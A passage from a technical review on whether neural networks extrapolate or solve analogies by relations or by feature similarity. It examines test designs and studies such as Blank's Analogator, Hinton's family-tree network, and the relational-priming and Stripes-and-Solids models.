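The choice of representation can remove the need to extrapolate. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 155.9% of the function's average size. When they gave an identical network the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x, the error fell to 0.3%. For example, 7 is outside the training range, but it has the same pair, (0.66, 0.75), as 0.72, which is inside. The pair also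 contains the answer, much as the input unit for "same as the previous item" did in the letter problem. We should credit the network for such a representation only if the network learned it.

A representation can be helpful without containing the answer. For example, a network might be trained on the function x² with inputs from −3 to 3. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a common type of network, whose output is made of straight pieces, continues its last piece beyond the data. If that piece has the curve's slope at 3, the network outputs 39 for an input of 8, where the correct answer is 64.

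Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, would instead describe 8 as a training point plus a difference, such as 3 + 5. The difference 5 also occurs in training, between −2 and 3, so only the combination is new. For a training point a and a difference D, the function is

(a + D)² = a² × 1 + a × 2D + 1 × D²

Each term multiplies something that depends only on a by something that depends only on D. A network with this form can learn both parts within their ranges and then combine them to get 9 + 30 + 25 = 64. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that the error on new combinations stays bounded if the true function has this form and training covers enough combinations. The method works by using the difference between two inputs, which is a relation, as a separate input.

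### Why ordinary test sets cannot decide

Networks are usually tested on examples set aside at random. This shows whether a network has memorised its training set, but it may not show which rule the network learned. For example, a certain polynomial differs from sin(x) by less than 1.1% between −π and π but diverges enormously from it outside that range, so test examples from within the range would barely distinguish the two.

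Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on telling such rivals apart from noisy data. Let ε be the typical difference between two rules inside the training range, σ the size of the noise and n the number of examples. For at least one of the two rules, any test that uses only those examples picks the right rule with a probability of at most

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and 100 examples, the limit is 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. It reaches 95% only at about 27,000 examples.

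Even without noise, a set of analogy problems can fail to show whether a network relies on features or relations. If the object that matches by features is also the correct answer by relation in every problem, adding more problems of the same kind won't help.

### What each test design can rule out

A more informative test changes something that the rival explanations depend on. The table lists the main designs. For the design that removes the question, a good result is a score near chance.

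| Design | A good result rules out | It leaves open | A bad result may only mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Recall of whole problems | Similarity through shared features | Training had too few combinations |
| Held-out symbols | Associations with particular symbols | Feature overlap between old and new symbols | The network can't encode or produce the new symbols |
| Extended ranges | Dependence on the trained values | A representation in which the new values are familiar | The network can't perceive the new values properly |
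| Lures that match on features | Choosing the closest feature match | Other cues to the answer | A preference for features, despite knowing the relation |
| Altered familiar problems | Recall of the familiar version | Practice with similar alterations | The alteration made the problem harder |
| Question removed | Shortcuts in what remains | Shortcuts that need the whole problem | A shortcut exists, but the network doesn't use it |
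| Statistically matched controls | Reliance on the matched statistics alone | Statistics that nobody matched | The controls happen to suit the network |
| Inspection of internal representations | Absence of information about the relation | Information that the network doesn't use | The analysis looked in the wrong place |

**Held-out pairs** are the least demanding of these tests. Hill and colleagues withheld one source domain for each of their seven target domains, which left 42 of the 49 pairings for training. The test problems then combined domains that the network had seen in training, but not as a pair.

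**Held-out symbols** give stronger evidence of extrapolation if the code is one-hot. With a distributed code, new symbols may share most of their features with old ones, so the test also needs a measure of overlap. The required output also matters. Boix-Adserà and colleagues separate tasks that require a label, such as +1 for "same", from tasks that require a symbol. A network might recognise a relation among new symbols but still be unable to output one of them.

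Tests that extend the range of values need similar care. Each domain in Hill and co-workers' puzzles had ten possible values. They withheld 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 from training to test interpolation, and 6 to 10 to test extrapolation. The first split includes some extrapolation, since 1 lies below 2, the lowest trained value. In the second, the test shapes are larger, darker or more numerous than any in training. If the network fails, the cause may be poor perception of the shapes rather than failure to learn the relation.

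**Lures** are wrong choices that help separate relational reasoning from shortcuts that usually give the same answer. In "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", a program could choose "fox" only because that word often appears near "wolf". *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes evidence that language models may solve some analogies in this way, from the third term alone. Adding "pack" to the choices would make the shortcut less reliable. Hill and colleagues went further and used wrong answers that each completed the target by a different relation, so only the source showed which relation to use. Failure with a lure is harder to interpret, as the children who chose the look-alike cat showed.

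Altered problems help prevent a model from answering by recall. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, used letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. If the order begins m, q, a, t, z, then replacing the last letter of "mqa" with its successor gives "mqt". Familiarity with the usual alphabet doesn't help, but looking up positions in a strange order adds work. Researchers should therefore test people on the same problems to measure how much difficulty the alteration adds.

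### Removing the question

Some tests can be solved without the part meant to require reasoning. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Hu and co-workers found this in RAVEN, a large set of visual puzzles with eight possible answers each. RAVEN's designers had made every wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, the wrong ones might include a small black pentagon, a large white pentagon and a large black triangle. Most of the choices are then large, most are black and most are pentagons, so choosing the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer. A network that received the eight answers without the puzzle scored about 90%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

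Hill and co-workers hid the source but left the target and its four possible answers visible. A network trained this way reached 97% when the wrong answers were chosen at random, but only 32% with the relational lures, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The 97% score proves that a shortcut existed, but a network that received the whole problem might have ignored it. Hill and co-workers ran this test to explain an earlier result. A network trained on whole problems with random wrong answers had scored only 45% when tested with relational lures on the withheld odd values, while a network trained with the lures had scored 93%. Together, the results suggest that the network trained with random wrong answers had learned the shortcut.

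### Matching the statistics

Removing the question reveals only shortcuts that work without it. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tried to control for statistical shortcuts more generally. They built two versions of a game, one based on rules and one with similar statistics but no rules.

The player sees a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles with one red tile exposed, and tries to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. In the rule-based version, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern, or a shape and its copy.

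Kumar and co-workers called their control boards metamers. To make them, they trained a separate network for each rule to predict the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48. They started with a random board, hid one tile at a time, and recoloured it according to the network's predicted probability of red. After 20 passes over the board, the result resembled the rule-based boards without following the rule exactly. The two kinds of board generally matched in their balance of red and blue tiles, in how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, and in how often three tiles in a chain did, but they differed on some of these measures for symmetrical and pyramid-shaped boards.

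The players were 800 people (50 for each version of each rule) and networks that learned by trial and error. Each network first trained on at least two million boards of the version it would face, while the people received only brief instructions.

People did better on the rule-based boards than on the metamers, while a recurrent network did better on the metamers. People beat the network on the rule-based boards, and the network's slight overall lead on the metamers was not significant (p = 0.341). Three other kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind today's language models, also did better on the metamers.

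Individual moves support the same conclusion. On one partly uncovered board with a copied shape, all ten people clicked near where the copy had to be, but the network did not. In some cases, networks trained only on rule-based boards even did better on metamers, which were not in their training data, than on new boards that followed the rule they were trained on.

There were exceptions to the pattern: the recurrent network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses, and people gained nothing significant from symmetry. People may also have had an advantage with the rules because they already know what a rectangle is. The networks may have had one with the metamers, because a neural network made them and their statistics may be easy for other networks to learn, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The experiment is good evidence that these networks relied on statistics where people used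 rules. It doesn't show whether much broader training would change that, and it involved no analogy between a source and a target.

### Looking beyond the answer

All these designs use only right and wrong answers as evidence of a solver's method. A more direct approach is to ask for the rule as well. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), models had to solve grid puzzles and state each transformation in words, and human judges decided whether each rule captured the intended idea. An earlier study had collected such rules from people, though only for the puzzles they had solved. Asking for the rule can expose a right answer that rests on the wrong rule, but a solver may also state a rule that it didn't use.

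Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. In the networks that Hill and co-workers trained with relational lures, hidden patterns grouped mainly by relation. The average distance was 5.2 between groups for different relations and 1.8 between groups for different domains. But the network trained without the lures had similar distances, 4.4 and 2.0, and the values varied widely. Grouping by relation is therefore weak evidence that a network's answers depend on it.

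A stronger test is to change the network's internal activity and check whether its answer changes. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) did this with language models and corrected up to 38.1% of their remaining errors on analogies. In some cases, the models had represented the relation but failed to apply it. A score alone could not have distinguished these failures from failures to represent the relation.

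## How did Analogator solve relational problems with feature similarity?

Blank expected a network to generalise only if there were regularities in how its inputs were coded, in how the training examples used them, or in both. A designer can reduce extrapolation to interpolation by choosing the code and the examples so that a new analogy falls among familiar ones.

### A scene code that leaves out relations

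Analogator's input specifies what each object in a scene is and where it is, but not how the objects are related. Blank described each object with a "what" vector, which has an entry for each attribute, and a "where" vector, which has an entry for each position. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives their outer product, a table with a row for each position and a column for each attribute. The code for the scene is the sum of the tables for all its objects.

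For example, this is the code for a white square above a black circle, if there are only two positions:

| | Black | White | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we added up the attributes without their positions, we would get 1, 1, 1, 1, the same totals as for a black square and a white circle. The positions show which attributes belong together, as long as no two objects overlap. No unit stands for "above", but we can infer that relation from the rows.

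Other researchers had used outer products to code named relations such as "over". Blank avoided naming relations because doing so in advance commits the program to one interpretation of the scene, as Chalmers and co-workers had complained. Blank also expected that a network given the names would rely on them and fail to generalise to domains with different relations.

### Two training steps

The training method is based on figure and ground, psychologists' terms for the part of a scene we attend to and the rest of it. Each analogy takes two steps.

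1. The network receives the source scene, along with a marker for the object that the hand points to. It has to output two maps, one with the location of that object (the figure) and one with the locations of the others (the ground).
2. The target scene replaces the source scene on the same input units. There is no hand this time. Instead, the network receives a copy of its own hidden pattern from step 1, on the units that held the marker. It has to output the figure and ground of the target, and the figure is its answer to the analogy.

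Back-propagation adjusted the weights after each step, using the correct maps. For scenes of shapes, the input had 294 units for the scene (six attributes at each of 7 × 7 positions) and 49 for the marker or the copied pattern. The hidden layer also had 49 units, so that its pattern would fit into those 49 input units.

The source and target share weights, so whatever the network learns about one also applies to the other. This sharing matters because Analogator is a kind of simple recurrent network, in which back-propagation stops at the copied pattern. The network therefore isn't directly trained on how its coding of the source contributed to errors in step 2. Step 1 doesn't require it to compare objects, since the marker already shows which one is the figure. But weights trained to detect a colour difference in the target will also respond to one in the source. This is probably how the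 copied pattern comes to include information about why the figure stands out.

### Parts of letters

The first experiments used 229 versions of the letter "a", drawn in pixels. Blank divided each one into a "brim", the stroke that hangs over the top, and a "body", the rest of the letter. The network was given one part of the source letter and had to mark the same part of the target letter. It trained on 1,374 pairs of letters.

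In a test with ten new letters, each used once for the brim and once for the body, the network got an average of 133 pixels wrong over the 20 problems, or more than six per problem. An average test letter had only 34 pixels switched on. A standard network with separate input units for source and target got 171 wrong and took about seven times as long to train, so sharing the weights helped.

These problems hardly require an analogy, because the source only has to indicate whether to mark the brim or the body. When Blank analysed the hidden patterns from step 1, the dimension of greatest variation alone separated the two cases cleanly. The network then has to find that part in the target, which is ordinary part recognition.

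Sliding the target letters up and down during training changed the kind of errors the networks made but did not significantly reduce them. Networks trained on letters in a fixed position tended to switch on pixels that were common in training, but one network trained on shifted letters marked a piece of the body that was shaped like the brim. That network had learned something about shape that did not depend on position, but it had not learned how the parts fit together.

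### Scenes of shapes

The second domain is closer to the puzzle of the black square and the white circle, because an object's role depends on its neighbours. Each scene had three objects, each a square, circle or triangle in red, green or blue. In all but the last experiment, the objects were near three of the scene's four corners.

| Problem | Training problems | Held-out problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
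| Same relative position | Up to 45,656 | 1,000 | 1,000 correct |
| Odd one out by shape or colour | 9,850 | 150 | 150 correct |
| Flips and rotations | Various | None reported | Not learned |
| Flips and rotations, with hints | 19,500 | 500 | 484 correct |
| Odd one out, random positions | Not stated | Not stated | Never above 95% |

In the relative-position problems, the source had three identical objects, and the target was the same arrangement rotated by zero to three corners. The network had to find where the marked object had gone. Blank counted 46,656 different problems, but the procedure he described seems to give far fewer. There are 108 sources, from four choices of empty corner, nine kinds of object and three choices of figure. Even if the target could use any of the nine kinds of object in any of the four rotations, there would be only 108 × 4 × 9 = 3,888 problems. Most of the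 1,000 test problems therefore probably repeated training problems, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the network could solve new ones.

The odd-one-out problems were more demanding. In the source, the marked object differed from two identical ones in either shape or colour. In the target, one object differed in shape and another in colour, and the network had to choose the one that differed in the same way as the marked object. For example, if the source showed a marked green circle with two blue circles, and the target showed a red triangle, a green triangle and a green square, the answer was the red triangle. The target's objects did not depend on the source's, so a network that always chose the closest match to the marked object would often have been wrong.

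A perfect score on 150 new problems rules out that strategy, but the network could still have relied on recall of the target scenes. Blank counted 1,080 possible targets. Each has two possible answers, depending on whether the source differs in shape or colour, which makes 2,160 cases. With 9,850 training problems drawn at random, each case came up between four and five times on average, and only about 1% never came up. A network that had learned to tell shape sources from colour sources, and had stored the answer to each case it saw in training, could have solved about 148 of the 150.

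When the target was a mirror image of the source, a rotated version, or both, the network could not learn the problems at all, although Blank tried many training settings and changed the problems partway through. Sometimes the marked object was one of a matching pair, so finding its counterpart required working out how the whole scene had changed.

Blank then added eight input units as hints, four for the amount of rotation and four for the type of flip. With these hints, the network solved 484 of 500 new problems. Blank pointed out that another network could easily learn to supply the hints. But the hints give the network the relation between the two scenes, and finding that relation is the hard part of the problem. If the marked object was at the top left and the scene has turned by one corner, the answer is at the top right, whatever the objects look like. With four corners, four rotations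 and four options for flipping, there are only 64 cases to learn. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network could relate two scenes.

In the last experiment, Blank repeated the odd-one-out problems with objects placed anywhere on the grid. Three different objects can be placed without overlap in thousands of ways, compared with 24 when they stand near the corners, so the network could no longer have succeeded by storing the target scenes. After hundreds of passes, it had learned the training problems but never got above 95% on new ones. If that figure is the share of problems solved, it is the best evidence from the shapes that the network had learned something general about odd ones out. But if it is the share of correct output units, as it was for the letters, it is much less impressive, because a network that left every output unit off would score 88%.

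Blank attributed the trouble with position mainly to Analogator's lack of an attention mechanism. Analogator also gives its answer in a single pass, so it can't return to the source to compare the two scenes again. None of the shape experiments withheld a colour or a shape from training, so they don't show whether the network could recognise an odd one out in a colour absent from its training.

### Hinton's family trees

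The third domain has no visible features. It comes from the family-tree network mentioned earlier, described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986). Hinton trained the network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The network received a person and one of 12 relations, such as Sophia and "mother", and had to output the person who completed the fact, in this case Lucia.

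The input had one unit for each person, so every pair of people was equally similar. Hinton wanted the network to learn more useful representations. One hidden unit might switch on for everyone in the oldest generation, and another could then use the rule that an old person's husband or wife is also old. Hinton called such rules micro-inferences. Several of them together can identify an answer that no single one could, and each helps with many facts. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to code her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too.

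According to Blank, the trained network had developed features for nationality, generation and branch of the family. In each run, it got at least three of the four held-out facts right, presumably with the help of these features.

That success was fragile. Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, trained a network of the same design on all the English facts and all but four of the Italian ones, using a faster method related to back-propagation. The network learned every training fact but failed on all four held-out ones. Its hidden patterns loosely separated the two families but showed little correspondence between the English people and their Italian counterparts.

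Melz then used a separate program to match people across the two family trees, such as Christopher and Roberto, the grandfathers at the top left. The network had to give matching people the same weights to and from all but one of the relevant hidden units. The remaining unit coded which family they belonged to. With these constraints, the network got all four held-out facts right. So ordinary generalisation by similarity was enough once matching people had similar representations, but another program had already found the analogy.

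Melz also noted that even a correct answer would not show that the network had used one family to reason about the other. If the network had learned that a person's sister is a woman of about the same age, it could infer that Sophia is Alfonso's sister without using their English counterparts, Charlotte and Colin.

### Analogies between families

Blank turned the facts into analogies and removed the names of the relations. For example, "Victoria is the daughter of Penelope" and "Angela is the daughter of Pierro" became one problem. The source scene was Victoria and Penelope, with Victoria as the figure. The target scene was Angela and Pierro, and the right answer was Angela.

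There were 1,008 such problems between the two families. The network trained on 1,000 of them and then solved the other eight. Blank conceded that this only required the network to fill in a few missing correspondences, whereas people make analogies between domains that nobody has matched up for them.

Blank next trained the network only on pairings within each family and tested it on pairings between families, and it failed. He reasoned that the network had no chance to learn to make analogies between two domains because its training contained no examples of them.

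To provide such examples, Blank increased the number of families to six and cut them all to the same six-person structure: two parents, their son and daughter, and the children's spouses. In the 1,768 training pairings, the English family and a new African family each appeared with the other four families but never with each other. The test used the 104 pairings between these two families.

The network got 88.5% of these right, or 92 of 104. Blank compared this with 2.8%, the chance of picking the right person out of 36, but that baseline is too low because the input includes both people in the target pair. A network that has learned to choose one of them would be right half the time by guessing. A score of 92 is still far above the 52 expected from such guessing, but it comes from one network, and the 104 pairings reuse the same 12 people, so they are not independent tests.

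### Goldstone's question

Robert Goldstone, a cognitive scientist on Blank's doctoral committee, asked how we know Analogator was doing more than the similarity-based generalisation long familiar from back-propagation.

Blank's first reply was that Analogator deliberately blurs the distinction between features and relations, so that a ring of shapes can have nearly the same code as a single circle. This is true in principle, because a large black circle and a ring of black triangles could fill the same positions in the "black" column of the code. But the experiments didn't test this, because every object in the shape scenes filled a 2 × 2 block and no single circle was coded as a ring.

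A second reply used the six families. The input doesn't name any relations, so family 1 could just as well be a bird and family 6 an aeroplane. The network would then have matched the parts of a bird to those of a plane without having been trained on that pair, which looks like a very abstract analogy. Relabelling the units would indeed change nothing in the network, but for the same reason we can't credit it with knowledge about birds and planes. It would have learned the correspondences from hundreds of solved analogies between each of them and four other things with the same structure.

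Blank also conceded that a network may solve a problem without using relations, even when the problem depends on them. Blank believed that Analogator does this by turning relational problems into "concrete, featural similarity judgments", and thought that only further experiments on larger problems could show whether this is a weakness or a strength.

The network could solve the six-family problems by feature similarity if it had one hidden feature for each person's generation and another for their sex. If the two people in the target belong to different generations, it could choose the one from the same generation as the figure in the source. If they belong to the same generation, it could choose the one of the same sex. It would then match a father and son to another father and son by generation, and a husband and wife to another couple by sex.

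This rule covers ten of the eleven relations. The exception is "sibling-in-law", which has the same name whether the figure is the man or the woman, so pairing by name could match a man with a woman. The network wouldn't need to represent "father of" or "wife of" as a relation between two people. We don't know that it used exactly these features, but they show that feature matching is enough to reach a score like 88.5%.

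### What the intermediate families contribute

Each person has a single input unit, which doesn't encode generation or sex, so the network would have to learn these from the way training uses each person. Training teaches the network to choose the father in families 2 to 5 when the English father is the figure in the source, and to choose the African father when a father from one of those four families is the figure. The simplest way to handle all these cases is to give every father a similar hidden pattern. If the network does so, it can match the English father to the African one without further training.

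Blank considered describing this as transitivity, with the English family mapped onto family 3 and family 3 onto the African family, but the network doesn't go through these steps when it answers. By the end of training, the correspondences are already built into its weights. The number of intermediate families also mattered, since the network did not generalise when Blank tried the task with only one. With a single intermediate family, the network may be able to learn each set of pairings separately. Having several families makes that harder and makes the hidden layer more likely to use one code for all of them.

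The test was new in only one of the senses distinguished earlier, and that sense means little here:

| Sense of extrapolation | Did the English–African test require it? |
|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull of the training inputs | Yes, but so does every new input made of zeros and ones |
| Outside the range of a feature | No, every person's unit had been both on and off |
| Outside Marcus's training space | No, for the same reason |
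| Unseen symbols | No, all 12 people had appeared in training |
| Unseen relation | No, all the relations had appeared in training |
| Unseen domain | No, only the pairing of the two families was new |

In Marcus's terms, then, the network was interpolating. Hill and colleagues used a similar design when they withheld some pairings of familiar domains. But because this test withheld every pairing between two whole families, it rules out recall of any direct link between an English person and an African one. It is therefore a much better test than the eight missing problems, and its result is the strongest in the thesis.

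Whether feature matching is a weakness depends on what we want the network to do. The network could discover useful features from pairings alone, even though the input made all people equally similar, which is a strength. Melz had needed a separate program to supply the correspondences. But the network could not have placed anyone from a seventh family, because that family's units would never have been on during training.

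The amount of training didn't worry Blank, because people also take years to start making less superficial analogies. A more serious problem is that the network needs solved analogies linking each family to other families. Suppose we trained it on analogies among five families but gave it only within-family pairings for the sixth. It could solve those with any consistent code, including one that represented the sixth family's parents with the hidden patterns used for children in the other five, and nothing in the training would correct this.

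The structure of the tree would be enough to correct it, since only two of the six people are parents. A program like Gentner's could use the sixth family's named relations to align it with the others, without any solved examples. Blank had asked whether a network could match people by the structure of their relations alone. Only the experiment without cross-family pairings tested this, and the network failed.

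## Can analogy emerge from error-driven learning alone?

Blank trained Analogator on hundreds of solved analogies. Two later groups trained networks only on ordinary facts, such as what a knife does to an apple or who owns a dog, and argued that analogy emerged as a by-product. Neither network had a component for matching a source with a target.

### Analogy as priming

In *Analogy as relational priming* (2008), Leech, Mareschal and Cooper proposed that children's first analogies are a form of priming, in which meeting one thing makes a related thing easier to bring to mind. In "apple is to cut apple as bread is to what?", the first pair brings cutting to mind, which then leads from bread to cut bread. Adults do show relational priming. In a commentary published with the article, Estes and Jones report that people understand "bird nest" more easily after "turtle cage", which also names an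 animal's home, but not after "cookie jar".

Leech and co-workers treat a relation as a transformation from one state to another. In their code, the vector for the second state is the vector for the first plus a fixed vector T, which stands for the relation. A simplified version might have three units, for "apple", "bread" and "cut":

| | Before | After | Difference T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
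| Bread | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The network is recurrent, which here means that activation passes back and forth between its layers until it settles. This lets it fill in the missing part of a familiar pattern. It handles the bread problem as follows:

1. During training, the network learns that an apple and a knife lead to a cut apple, that bread and a knife lead to cut bread, and so on for other objects and changes. It also learns cases in which an object stays as it is. It never trains on an analogy.
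2. In the test, it first receives the apple as the "before" state and the cut apple as the "after" state. It fills in the missing knife, and its hidden units settle into a pattern associated with cutting.
3. Bread then replaces the apple, and the "after" state is left blank. Activity from the first pair still favours cutting, so the network completes the pattern with cut bread.

Bread alone would not have determined the answer, since the network had also learned that bread can stay whole. But it had already learned that a knife turns bread into cut bread, so the only new step in the test is inferring the knife from the first pair. This prior training is reasonable in a model of children, who also know about cutting before they take such tests, but it means the test doesn't require the network to apply cutting to anything new.

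The code makes the task easier still. In the simplified version, a cut apple and cut bread share an active unit, so the network could recognise cutting from the cut apple without comparing it with the whole one. The relation is thus encoded as a feature, as it was with the input unit for "same as the previous item".

### Seven findings about children

Leech and colleagues list seven findings about how analogy develops and report that their network reproduced them all. Children do better with relations they know well, and they improve in one domain at a time. They make some analogies without prompting. They show the relational shift, and they can solve problems in which appearance and relations conflict, although these may be harder. After learning suitable names for relations, three-year-olds can solve conflict problems that children normally can't solve until five. Finally, a study that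 followed 80 children aged six to eight found a sudden jump in scores, with more erratic answers and slower responses at about the same time.

The first two matches are weak evidence for priming, because any network that learns relations one by one will solve analogies about cutting only after it has learned about cutting. The sudden jump is more interesting, because nobody designed the network to produce it.

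The model also predicts that, at some point in development, a child will be able to solve an analogy in one direction but fail when the source and target are swapped. The source supplies two terms and the target only one, so a poorly learned relation should do more harm in the target. Leech and co-workers think this asymmetry would be hard to explain with structure-mapping theories.

### The Stripes and the Solids

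Thibodeau, Flusberg and colleagues (2013), in *An Emergent Approach to Analogical Inference*, tested whether a network could use what it had learned about one family to infer missing facts about another. They adapted a semantic network that Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had used to model how children acquire general knowledge. Several critics had argued that networks of this type could not reason about relations.

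The network completes statements. One input unit stands for the subject, such as a particular dog, and another for the relation, such as "pet of". The subject's unit feeds six hidden units, which learn a code for each subject. A second hidden layer, with 16 units, combines this code with the relation and activates the output units for the answer. Back-propagation trains the weights.

The training statements describe two families, the Stripes and the Solids, each with a mother, father, daughter, son and dog. The statements give their names, categories (such as "human" and "parent"), looks, and relations to each other. The training set leaves out who walks the Solids' dog, which is the test question.

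In the most informative version, the Stripes' son both owns and walks the Stripes' dog, while the Solids' daughter owns the Solids' dog. Three ways of working out who walks the Solids' dog then give different answers. If the network relies on the similarity of the two dogs, it should choose the Stripes' son. If it matches the families person by person, it should choose the Solids' son. If it has learned that the owner walks the dog, it should choose the Solids' daughter.

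After 10,000 passes through the training set, the network favoured the Solids' daughter. Over ten runs, her output unit was significantly more active than those of both sons and the dog. Early in training, the network had preferred the Stripes' son, and Thibodeau and colleagues compare this change to children's relational shift. But the network may simply have associated the Stripes' son with "walked by" early on, because he was the answer in the only training statement that used that relation.

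Thibodeau and co-workers varied the problem to rule out other explanations:

| Version | Preferred answer for the Solids' dog |
|---|---|
| The daughter owns and walks the dog in the Stripe family too | Solids' daughter |
| No Stripe family | The dog itself |
| The Stripes' son owns and walks their dog | Solids' daughter |
| The same, with a second son in the Stripe family | Solids' daughter |
| The same, with each subject coded by its looks | Solids' daughter |
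| The same, with no output units shared between families | Solids' daughter |
| Four families, each with a different dog walker | Solids' daughter |
| Four families, two with a different structure | Solids' daughter |
| The same, without "pet of" and with more things to own | Solids' daughter |

The second version shows that the network needed the Stripes, because information about who owned the Solids' dog was not enough. The sixth shows that the network did not rely on output features common to both families, such as "parent" or "grey hair".

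### What lines up the two families?

Thibodeau and co-workers attribute the result to shared weights. The weights start close to zero, so the network at first treats every person and every relation as nearly the same. Training separates two of them only when treating them alike causes errors. Because both families use the same hidden units, the network can reduce its errors efficiently by using one dimension to distinguish the families and the others to represent positions within a family. Learning a new fact about one family then changes the network's predictions for the other.

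An analysis of the third version is consistent with this account. By 1,300 passes, the six-unit codes for the members of one family had lined up with those for their counterparts in the other. But in that version the two mothers also shared output features such as "adult", "parent" and "mom", which could have made their codes similar even without the relations. Melz's network had no such features for people, and its English and Italian families hardly lined up.

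The network may be able to answer the test question without lining up the families. For the Stripes' dog, "pet of" and "walked by" have the same answer, the son. The easiest way to learn both statements is to let the two relation units have similar effects on the hidden layer. Asking who walks the Solids' dog then produces nearly the same hidden pattern as asking whose pet it is, and the network has already been trained to answer the second question with the daughter. This would work even if the families shared no output units.

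This is still a useful generalisation, and Thibodeau and co-workers do not wholly reject the idea that one relation simply mirrors another. They point out that the network never receives two relations at once, so it can't link them by direct association. It has to learn that they behave alike, but this is a similarity between two familiar inputs.

The last version in the table was designed to test this explanation. Without "pet of", no training statement that starts with the Solids' dog leads to the daughter, so the network would have to work backwards from the statement that she owns the dog. The other families' dog walkers were a son, a mother and a father. The daughter's unit was more active than theirs, though only just for the mother (p = 0.05). But the reported comparisons appear to involve only these three people from other families, so a network that had learned only that someone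 in a dog's own family walks it could have passed. Comparing the daughter with her own brother and parents would have been a much better test.

No version tests a new symbol. The Solids' dog, the relation "walked by" and the daughter all appear in training, and only their combination is new. In Marcus's terms, the test question lies inside the training space. The results therefore can't distinguish relational extrapolation from learned similarity, and the results from the bread problem can't either.

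### The amount of training

Critics had long complained that networks need thousands of exposures to learn what a person can learn from one. Thibodeau and colleagues reply that their network models a slow learning system in the brain that works alongside a fast one. They add that a pass through the training set need not correspond to one experience, since the brain may replay an experience many times. Most versions of the network were answering correctly after 2,000 to 3,000 passes.

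Their other reply is that people rarely start from nothing. To test how much this matters, they trained a network on the Solids alone for 5,000 passes and then trained it on the new fact that the daughter walks the dog. It learned this in 78 further passes on average, compared with 1,318 for a network trained on the fact from the start. Prior knowledge helps, but this comparison uses only one family, so it involves no analogy.

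A further experiment involved two families, the Solids and the Stripes. The network trained for 5,000 passes without any information about who walks either family's dog, then learned that the Stripes' daughter walks theirs. Thibodeau and co-workers report that its answer about who walks the Solids' dog also changed, but the statistic they give is for the dog's output unit, presumably a mistake for the daughter's. They measured the change after another 5,000 passes, so it is not evidence of fast analogical learning.

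### Relations that are new or are not changes

The commentators on the 2008 model questioned whether it could ever handle relations in general. Phillips returned to the cyclic problems with three shapes, which practised adults can complete from a single pair. The network would need training on every pair, and earlier training could even cause errors, since a cross that predicts a star in one problem might predict a bar in the next.

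Leech and colleagues had argued that seemingly new things usually have much in common with old ones. For example, we understand squares moving on a screen by using what we know about moving objects. This argument is a good reply for many everyday analogies, but it doesn't answer Phillips, because nothing about a cross or a star indicates which one predicts the other.

Costello showed that some perfectly familiar relations don't fit the model's code either. Suppose Iraq threatens the United States and the United States threatens Iraq. If a single vector T represents "threatens", then

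United States = Iraq + T

Iraq = United States + T

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Iraq = Iraq + 2T, so T must be zero, but zero already stands for "stays the same". Costello accepted the code for irreversible changes such as cutting, but thought other relations would need a different code.

Petrov similarly argued that a transformation has one result for each starting point, whereas Ann may be taller than both Beth and Chris. Holyoak and Hummel, who had built a rival model, suspected that the network could not even solve "cut apple is to apple as cut bread is to what?" without more training, because it had been trained only on the change from whole to cut. They did not test this.

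In *Growing cognition from recycled parts*, Leech, Mareschal and Cooper (2008) responded to the commentaries, discussing whether any relation could be a transformation, whether priming is sufficient for analogy, and how to deal with more complex cases. They still held that analogy grows out of simpler abilities and that a theory has to explain how it develops. Costello's algebra still applies to any code that adds one fixed vector for each relation, so defending the wider theory requires giving up that code or limiting its scope.

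### Several objects at once

A four-term problem requires only one relation at a time. Doumas and Richland asked how the network could match "x kicks y" and "y kicks z" with "a hits b" and "b hits c", where y has to correspond to b in both places. They also pointed out that the three- and four-year-olds in the study with the look-alike cat identified the main relation in the pictures 90% of the time, yet did worse when a problem had a second relation. Knowledge of the relation therefore can't explain all of children's progress.

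Leech and co-workers had anticipated the problem of complex analogies. In their last simulation, the network compared the Gulf War with the Second World War by applying priming repeatedly. A control process suppressed parts of the network so that it could move from one pair of countries or leaders to the next. On this view, mapping whole situations is a later, deliberate skill that builds on a simpler one, and many analogies don't need it. For example, people can make a political point by comparing Saddam Hussein with Hitler without anyone working out who corresponds to Churchill.

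That may be true of the politics, but the simulation is weak evidence that priming can produce a consistent mapping. Leech and co-workers chose the relevant facts by hand. Holyoak and Hummel observed that the description of the Second World War left out the United States, so the network never had to choose between Britain and Roosevelt's America while keeping leaders matched with their countries. Markman and Laux added that the control process seemed to intervene at exactly the right moments. Leech and co-workers admitted they had not explained where this control comes from.

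Thibodeau and colleagues also acknowledge that their network can't represent some analogies. For example, if John loves Mary and Mary loves Bill, John may be jealous of Bill. If Sally loves Fred and Fred loves Tina, we can likewise infer that Sally may be jealous of Tina. The researchers expect that a recurrent network could learn this kind of problem, but they did not build one.

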